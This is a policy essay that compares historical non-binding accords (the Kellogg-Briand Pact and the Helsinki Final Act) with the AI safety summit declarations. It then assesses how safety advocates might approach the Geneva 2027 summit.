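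The Pact also helped the United States take sides in the Second World War before it joined the fighting. Hersch Lauterpacht, a professor of international law in England, advised the US attorney general, Robert Jackson, that the Pact had made aggressive war unlawful, so neutral countries no longer had to treat both sides alike. Jackson used this argument in 1941 to defend Lend-Lease, the American programme of military aid to the Allies.

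In 1945 Robert Jackson was the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, where the Allies charged Nazi leaders with "crimes against peace", meaning planning or waging aggressive war. In his opening speech he said that the Pact had "altered the legal status of a war of aggression". The German defence lawyer Hermann Jahrreiss had good answers, as Sellars shows. Governments had reserved the right to judge for themselves whether they were acting in self-defence. The Pact did not make individuals liable, and nobody had suggested prosecuting anyone over the invasions of Manchuria, Ethiopia or Finland. The British prosecutor, Hartley Shawcross, replied that the unpunished invasions were "a failure of the policeman, not of the law".

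The judges sided with the prosecution, holding that a court must ultimately be able to examine a claim of self-defence if international law is to have any force. Sellars thinks the defence's reading was closer to what the signatories meant in 1928, and that the prosecutors stretched the Pact beyond that.

A government that endorses a text can't control how others will read it twenty years later. But the Allies used the Pact to prosecute German and Japanese leaders only after winning World War II. By then, the kind of war the Pact was meant to prevent had killed about 70 million people. If governments first make serious use of the Bletchley warning after an AI catastrophe, it may help them assign blame, but it will have failed to prevent the harm it warned about.

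The Pact's most lasting legacy may be the ban on force in the UN Charter, which governments signed a few months before the Nuremberg trial. The Charter requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against other states. Hathaway and Shapiro trace this ban to the Pact, partly through James Shotwell, a historian who promoted the Pact and wrote an early draft of the Charter in 1942. Stephen Wertheim, one of their reviewers, objects that American planners borrowed more from the League of Nations and from wartime alliances. He points out that Shotwell's draft provided for a council of great powers and no general assembly. The Charter also has a Security Council that can authorize force, which the Pact lacked.

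### Whether the Pact made war rarer

Hathaway and Shapiro's best evidence is a dataset of more than 800 transfers of territory between 1816 and 2014. States conquered territory from each other an average of 1.21 times a year before 1928 and 0.26 times a year after 1948. The area they took each year fell by 95 per cent, from 295,486 to 14,950 square kilometres. Conquest declined only slightly between 1928 and 1948, but nearly all the conquests from those years were undone after the Second World War.

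Glennon (2017), in *How Not to End War*, replies that the result depends on a narrow definition of conquest. It leaves out wars in which the winner did not claim sovereignty over the land, so neither Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia nor the American invasion of Iraq counts. He reports that 45 wars of all kinds between states began in the seventy years after 1928, compared with 37 in the seventy years before. Average battlefield deaths per war doubled, from about 224,000 to 449,000.

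These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The number of sovereign states has more than tripled since 1945, so the average state fought less often even though the total number of wars rose. The Second World War accounts for 77 per cent of the later deaths and the First World War for most of the earlier ones, so the comparison is mostly between two world wars. But Glennon is right about the definition, because governments had renounced war altogether, and a decline in one kind of war is less than they promised.

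The critics also doubt that the Pact caused the decline. In the debate published by Jackson and colleagues, the political scientist John Mueller argues that the First World War had already turned people against war, and that the world would have turned out much the same without the Pact. Hathaway and Shapiro answer that Stimson gave the Pact as his reason for refusing to recognize Japan's conquest. They see nothing else between 1928 and 1932 that would explain such a break with past practice, but they concede that governments would probably have restricted war some other way if the Pact had failed.

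There is much better evidence that people used the Pact for particular purposes than that it made the world more peaceful. Stimson, Robert Jackson and Shawcross all cited it when they needed a legal argument. But conquest became rare only after 1945, when states also had to consider the UN, nuclear weapons and a dominant United States.

In Wertheim's darker reading, the great powers outlawed war to keep the territory they already had, and Germany, Italy and Japan then hurried to seize empires before it was too late. If governments agreed to limit frontier AI while the United States was ahead, China might likewise speed up, seeing the limit as a way to make the American lead permanent.

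#### Wars that nobody declares

States also adapted to the ban by changing what they called their wars. Wertheim notes that the US Congress has not formally declared war since the Second World War, although presidents have kept sending troops into battle. Governments say they are defending themselves, policing a region or taking measures short of war. Glennon writes that when states have given a legal reason for using force since 1945, it has almost always been self-defence.

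After the Pact, governments kept fighting wars but came under more pressure to justify them. In that sense the Pact had some success in making war less normal, even though the constant excuses look like organized hypocrisy and critics treat them as proof that it failed. The AI declarations contain no renunciation of racing that could create similar pressure, so a government that says it wants to win at AI has little to justify.

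### Borders in exchange for human rights at Helsinki

The Soviet Union wanted other states to accept eastern Europe's postwar borders. Western governments wanted commitments on human rights and on contact between people in the two blocs. After two years of negotiations, 35 states included both in the *Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1975). They agreed to regard each other's frontiers as "inviolable". They also promised to respect human rights and confirmed the right of individuals "to know and act upon" their rights.

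Both sides protected their interests in the Helsinki Final Act. The West kept a clause that allowed states to change frontiers peacefully and by agreement, and the Soviet bloc got a principle against interference in internal affairs. The Act also states that it is not eligible for registration with the UN as a treaty. Many observers expected non-interference to take precedence whenever it conflicted with human rights.

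But communist governments published the text at home, and citizens used it to petition for their rights, according to World History Commons. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to monitor Soviet compliance and report abuses to the West. Activists soon formed similar groups in Kyiv, Lithuania and Georgia. In Czechoslovakia, the arrest of members of a rock band helped prompt Charter 77, a public appeal for human rights whose founders included the playwright Václav Havel. Charter 77 cited the Final Act and two UN human rights covenants that the country had ratified. Like the Dutch judges in the Urgenda climate case, the Czechoslovak dissidents combined a non-binding text with binding law.

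Congress created the US Helsinki Commission in 1976, and the president had to send it regular reports on how states were carrying out the Final Act. In his letter accompanying the US Department of State's *First Semiannual Report on the Implementation of the Helsinki Final Act* (1976), President Ford recalled what he had said on signing: "Our peoples will be watching and measuring our progress." In November 1976, members of Congress visited 18 signatory states to check on progress and meet officials and private groups, according to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Report of the Study Mission to Europe* (1976). NATO kept its own record, and its *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1976) was already its third, less than a year and a half after the signing.

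The signatories had also agreed to meet again and review what each had done.

| Review meeting | What came of it on human rights |
|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1977–78 | American delegates criticized Soviet abuses, but the closing document did not mention human rights |
| Madrid, 1980–83 | States added commitments, including on trade unions and religious freedom |
| Vienna, 1986–89 | States agreed on a procedure for questioning each other about human rights cases and getting a reply |

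After Belgrade, an observer could reasonably have called the Helsinki process a failure. It survived because the delegates there had at least set a date for the next meeting, where the same promises were still on the agenda. In 1991 the member states went further and allowed missions of independent experts to investigate.

#### Did Helsinki help to end communism?

Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, argues that the human rights norms in the Final Act contributed directly to the fall of communism in eastern Europe by changing what East and West negotiated about and giving scattered opposition groups a common platform. This fits the spiral model, with the Final Act as the tactical concession.

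The Final Act gave activists a better argument because their governments had endorsed its words, but it did not protect them from the police. A Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp in 1978, and arrests and exile forced the Moscow group to disband in 1982. Two years after the signing, the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Implementation of the Final Act* (1977) still expressed confidence in the agreement's potential but found much of it "yet to be realized".

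The Soviet bloc also fell for other reasons. Its economies were stagnating, several of its governments were deep in debt to the West, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to send troops to save those governments. If he had sent troops, the Helsinki groups might be known today mainly for a brave effort that failed.

Thomas's claim is most convincing about the opposition itself. The Final Act helped dissidents find each other, attract foreign support and state their demands in terms their own governments had accepted. When the Czechoslovak regime collapsed, people from Charter 77 were ready to take over, and Havel became president that December. That is a substantial effect for a text with no legal force, even if the regime would have collapsed without it.

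### What made the words usable

Four conditions helped people use the Final Act to pressure its signatories: it had specific provisions, the signatories had scheduled reviews, domestic groups could cite the text, and a powerful state was willing to press the others. All but the reviews overlap with the conditions for rhetorical entrapment. The reviews gave critics a fixed occasion to complain.

The Pact met only some of the conditions. Its ban on war was fairly clear, and powerful states eventually invoked it against Germany and Japan. But it provided for no reviews, and nobody inside those countries could safely hold their leaders to it. Without that pressure, it took a world war to give the Pact much effect. Two cases aren't enough to prove which conditions are essential, so the table is only a rough guide to how usable the AI declarations are.

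| Condition | Helsinki Final Act | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific provisions | Yes | Partly: a clear warning, but no required action | Partly: ministers promised risk thresholds | No | No |
| Scheduled reviews | Yes | No | Partly: a target date for the thresholds, but no review | No | No |
| Domestic groups able to cite the text | Yes, at great personal risk | Yes, in democracies | Yes, in democracies | Partly: little to cite | Partly: little to cite |
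| Powerful state willing to press | Yes: the United States | No | No | No | No |

Seoul scores best, because someone could have checked whether the thresholds were ready in time. They were not, and no government had to explain why. Holding another summit does not amount to a review. At Belgrade, the Soviet delegates had to listen to complaints about promises they had made at Helsinki, while each AI summit has largely discussed what its host chose.

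The AI declarations' strongest point is that campaign groups such as PauseAI can publish and protest freely in London, which Orlov could not do in Moscow. So far, these groups have got more use out of companies' promises, which are more specific, than out of the declarations. People in China who want stricter limits on AI have less freedom to confront their government.

The hardest gap to fill is the lack of a powerful state willing to press others. When the United States pressed the Soviet Union to stop jailing dissidents, the United States could meet the same demand at home without giving up power. A state that pressed others to slow down frontier AI would have to accept the same limit itself. The United States has the most leverage and rejects the idea. Britain has promised to raise control of AI when it leads the G20 in 2027, but it has much less to offer or withhold.

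The Soviet Union also accepted the Final Act's language on human rights in exchange for the language it wanted on borders. At the AI summits, no government has accepted a specific duty on safety in return for something it badly wanted, such as access to chips.

### Declarations that nobody remembers

The Pact and the Final Act are a biased sample because they are famous for uses people eventually found for them, and historians write fewer books about declarations that led to nothing. The survey of non-binding environmental goals by Benveniste and her co-authors, which avoids some of this bias, found that few of the goals could have changed what governments did.

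The 1907 Hague declaration on balloons is a closer parallel to AI because it concerned a new and dangerous technology. Its parties agreed not to drop explosives "from balloons or by other new methods of a similar nature". It bound them only in wars among themselves, and military powers including Germany and France did not join. It restrained no one in either world war. The ban was to last until the end of a third Hague peace conference, where governments could have revised it as aircraft improved, but that conference never met.

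## Whether safety advocates should invest in summit diplomacy

Groups that campaign for limits on frontier AI are small, so working on a summit text leaves them less time to work on legislation. They can work inside the summits on wording and technical follow-up, protest from outside, build a smaller coalition, pursue a treaty, or push for national laws. Many do several of these at once. For example, PauseAI published the parliamentarians' letter to Google and also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement to prohibit the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI.

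### What advocates gained and lost at the summits

Safety advocates did well at the first two summits. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race rhetoric in 2018, looks back on them in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He writes that the series began with three ambitions: stronger science on frontier risks, a venue where companies could present and improve their safety frameworks, and cooperation on dangers that cross borders. By the Seoul summit, an interim edition of the safety report was out and more companies had promised frameworks.

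Advocates lost much of this ground in Paris. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, organizations hastily arranged their own sessions in hotels around the city to discuss security threats and company frameworks, while discussion of the new safety report took place in a back room. He admits that he and many others underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. He also cites a report in The Times that the United States insisted on a statement with no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The final text mentions the environment and the UN, so France evidently kept those subjects despite American objections, but it left out existential risk, which its own summit chief had dismissed.

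Herbie Bradley complained that the leaked Paris draft contained only platitudes, telling Transformer that he could find nothing concrete in it on technical research or government testing of AI systems. He also thought Britain should strongly consider refusing to sign if the United States refused, and both governments did refuse.

Advocates with other causes got more from the Paris summit. The energy observatory matched recommendations that The Future Society had received in a consultation beforehand, and Nick Moës, the group's director, called the public interest AI platform "promising". Reporters Without Borders, in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, welcomed the phrase on information integrity but warned that governments had committed to no concrete measures. Governments could easily grant these requests because an observatory and a phrase don't slow any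 country's AI industry.

Safety advocates got a shared collection of testing tools from the New Delhi summit, but no warning they could quote. The November 2026 declaration promised shutdown mechanisms but included no risk limits.

### The case for each strategy

The main advantage of working inside summit diplomacy is access. Stanciuc reports that Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the November talks, although the United States did not sign the text. Advocates in those talks had a chance to address a government that was refusing international oversight.

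Inside work also includes technical preparation. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that the organization brought more than 140 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups to London in late 2025. The organization had already helped run a workshop on AI incidents with OECD experts. A year later, incident reporting was the request with the widest support. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have put incident reporting on the agenda without any workshop, but officials who want to act quickly after an incident need someone who has already worked out how to classify incidents.

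PauseAI's letter about Google is the strongest example of outside pressure. A group that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill can accuse it of breaking its word, and the letter got some answers. But the campaigners had a case only because Google had made a specific promise at Seoul. Protesters who can't point to such a promise are easier to ignore. In June 2026, critics of the G7 held a counter-summit in Geneva on AI and inequality, according to Swissinfo's *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI* (2026). They could set their own agenda, but they had no written commitment to hold the leaders to.

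#### A treaty or a smaller coalition

CeSIA, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) argued that fragmented national efforts can't manage a technology that crosses borders. The campaign asked governments to agree on prohibitions, with enforcement, by the end of 2026.

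The campaign's best argument is that red lines are "the lowest common denominator" on which even rivals can agree. Its list of supporters makes this somewhat more credible, since it includes Chinese research institutes and the company Z.ai, along with senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The campaign also cites the Seoul summit as evidence that companies accept the need for red lines, and wants an agreement to "build upon and enforce" their voluntary commitments. Z.ai's signature is less reassuring, because by mid-2026 the company still had not published the framework it promised at Seoul.

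In July 2026 Guterres made red lines one of his four priorities for AI, IISD reported. But by early December, less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments had not reached an agreement. The campaign offers examples of red lines, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but endorses none in particular. Not endorsing any probably helped it collect signatures, much as vague wording helped the declarations. Segerie, who leads CeSIA and the campaign, agreed with critics that the next step was "pushing for concrete red lines".

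ControlAI asks for something more definite, an international treaty banning superintelligence. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that states could enforce a ban because the most advanced AI depends on very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the best chips, ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print them, and the American firm Nvidia designs most of them. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. In his plan, the United States would prohibit superintelligence at home and then lead an agreement whose members would use sanctions and export controls against anyone who tried to build it.

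Miotti concedes that Washington has little interest in such a deal. He wants to move quickly because he expects better algorithms and smaller hardware to make monitoring harder, perhaps within a few years. Inspectors also can't enforce a ban on superintelligence until someone defines superintelligence in terms they can measure. Governments failed at an easier version of that task when they let the Seoul thresholds lapse.

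Ó hÉigeartaigh preferred a narrower process. He thought steering the New Delhi summit back towards Bletchley's goals would be a mistake, because a meeting that tried to cover extreme risk, inclusion and growth would produce watered-down results on all three. He wanted Britain and the United States to work together on testing frontier models and later bring in allies, with a country such as Singapore as a bridge to China. He also thought a major security incident might change governments' minds, and that rivals might begin by cooperating against criminals and other non-state actors.

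Events in 2026 confirmed much of this. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models followed a serious incident, and Finland and Norway led it without using the summit series. Bessent described the aim of the US–China talks in almost exactly Ó hÉigeartaigh's terms. Finland has since promoted the Call elsewhere, and its minister Lulu Ranne said that it had been heeded at the Barbados summit, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Ó hÉigeartaigh had also hoped that a tight focus on security would make it easier to win American support, but the Trump administration still rejected an international structure.

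#### National law

The Future of Life Institute responded to the September calls twice, and both times it wanted more than diplomacy. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls for coordination and then listed what "every country" should do immediately:

- license companies only if they can guarantee that their systems are safe and controllable, before development and again before release
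- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if it is serious
- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
- exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from the national market

Four days later, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, called the leaders' proposal for an international institution and the companies' offer to admit inspectors "excellent first steps". He warned governments not to shield companies from lawsuits. He also asked governments to invest in hardware verification, technology that could let states check how others use their AI chips, to make a deal including both China and the United States possible. Brakel said heads of state had now recognized "for the first time" that companies can't manage the risks alone, which gives the earlier summits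 very little credit.

National law is attractive because a government can pass it without a rival's consent. The EU, California and New York have already turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. Aguirre's last demand would give some leverage even to countries with no frontier laboratory, because they could refuse to let a company sell there. But a small market gives little leverage, and a sales ban wouldn't stop the company from developing the model elsewhere. Opponents can also object that the same law won't bind China. Brakel's proposal for verification partly addresses that objection, but it would take time to develop.

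### A break-even rule

An advocate can compare a summit with these alternatives by using a simple rule. Taking part is worthwhile if

*p* × *V* > *L* + *A*

where *p* is the chance that someone later uses the text to win a limit, *V* is the value of that use, *L* is the cost of legitimizing a weak process, and *A* is what the same effort would achieve elsewhere. A minister who points to campaigners in the room as proof that safety is in good hands would add to *L*.

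The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a group values a successful use of the text at 100 points and gives it a 5 per cent chance, so the expected benefit is 5 points. It estimates that legitimizing the summit would do 2 points of harm, and thinks it could gain 4 points by working on a national bill instead. Together these come to 6 points, which is more than the expected benefit, so the group should stay away. Going would be justified only if the chance of success were above 6 per cent.

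The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their starting values.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Net result at the low end | Net result at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of later use (*p*) | 5% | 1–20% | −5 | +14 |
| Value of that use (*V*) | 100 | 50–200 | −3.5 | +4 |
| Cost of legitimizing (*L*) | 2 | 0–5 | +1 | −4 |
| Value of effort elsewhere (*A*) | 4 | 1–8 | +2 | −5 |

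Any of the four can reverse the decision, but the chance of later use matters most in this example because its range is so wide. The record suggests it does vary that much, since critics and drafters have used the companies' Seoul commitments, while the 2026 calls did not draw on the governments' own declarations.

A safety group should count only how much its own work raises the chance of getting a sentence into the declaration. If the host would have written the same sentence anyway, the group gains nothing by attending. If the group has a good chance of passing a law at home, the value of working on that instead could also outweigh every other consideration.

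Commenting on drafts takes a group's time but lends the summit little legitimacy, while signing or publicly praising the result lends it much more. A group can therefore do the technical work and wait until it has seen the final text to decide whether to endorse it.

### What to demand before endorsing a summit

Safety advocates should first seek promises worded specifically enough that a journalist could, a year later, name a government that had broken them. "Deepen understanding of security aspects" is too vague for that, but a promise to require independent tests before a frontier model's release would be specific enough if the text defined which models it covered.

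Advocates should also ask for a review date, like those in the Helsinki process, that would apply no matter who hosts the next meeting. Each government should have to publish a report before the review on what it has done. The text should also restate earlier warnings so that critics can still rely on them.

If advocates can win only one of these, they should choose the specific promise. The Seoul summit set no review of the companies' commitments, but outsiders checked them anyway because they were specific enough to check. The New Delhi declaration contains very little that a review could check. Advocates should refuse any text that offers a liability shield, even if the rest of it is good, because the shield would remove one of the few existing means of enforcement.

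Hosts may not care much whether campaigners endorse their summit. France went ahead without the signatures of Britain and the United States, which mattered far more than campaigners' endorsements. An advocate's refusal to endorse should matter more to a host that depends on a reputation for trustworthiness, as the next host does.

### Geneva, June 2027

The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will help shape the agenda. The Swiss Federal Council promises in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that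 sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political outcomes.

Swiss officials know that safety can drop off a summit's agenda. The foreign ministry (EDA) discussion paper *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) notes that Paris, unlike Bletchley and Seoul, did not concentrate on risks. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Ambassador Schneider promised to build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits. But Swiss plans have already shifted. According to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, President Guy Parmelin said in February 2026 that the Geneva summit would focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules, but the plans published in August do not mention international law.

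The results of a consultation that spring were also mixed for safety advocates. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) draws on a roundtable and 55 written submissions, which it does not treat as a representative sample. Contributors were frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation. They wanted a few practical results, such as templates for auditing AI systems. The organizers recommended "a credible follow-up mechanism" but advised against "a universal treaty process". The two most prominent subjects were trusted digital infrastructure and the effects of AI on security, humanitarian law and human rights, including military uses, which earlier summits had left out. Loss of control over frontier models was not prominent.

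Members of the Swiss parliament are pressing for a more ambitious summit. *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (Andrey, 2026), a column by a Green member, calls for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks and for independent testing of models. Members from every parliamentary group proposed a motion to pursue these goals and fund the work, and the government now recommends accepting it. Andrey wants Geneva to do for critical AI systems what Basel does for banks. The Basel standards have no legal force until countries write them into their own rules, so this model would combine summit diplomacy with national law.

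| Condition | Example of wording to ask for | Geneva so far |
|---|---|---|
| Specific promise | Each government will require independent tests before a frontier model's release | Two broad priorities |
| Review date | Governments will examine progress at the 2028 summit | None in the August plans; GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation recommend follow-up |
| Reporting duty | Each government will publish a progress report by March 2028 | None in the August plans |
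| No weakening | Governments reaffirm the Bletchley warning and the Seoul promise on thresholds | Schneider promises to build on earlier outcomes |

These plans give advocates good reason to join the consultations, but not yet to promise an endorsement. The Swiss government has opened its "Road to Geneva" preparatory events to civil society. It also plans to work with the United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The Emirates signed the Call for Control, so advocates could ask both hosts to jointly announce that the 2028 summit will review what governments promise in Geneva. The review would then not depend on a new host's priorities.

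If the Geneva summit follows the same timetable as Paris, advocates will have to propose wording in spring 2027. EU delegations discussed drafts of the Paris statement between 27 and 10 days before that summit opened, so the Geneva drafts would circulate between 25 May and 11 June.
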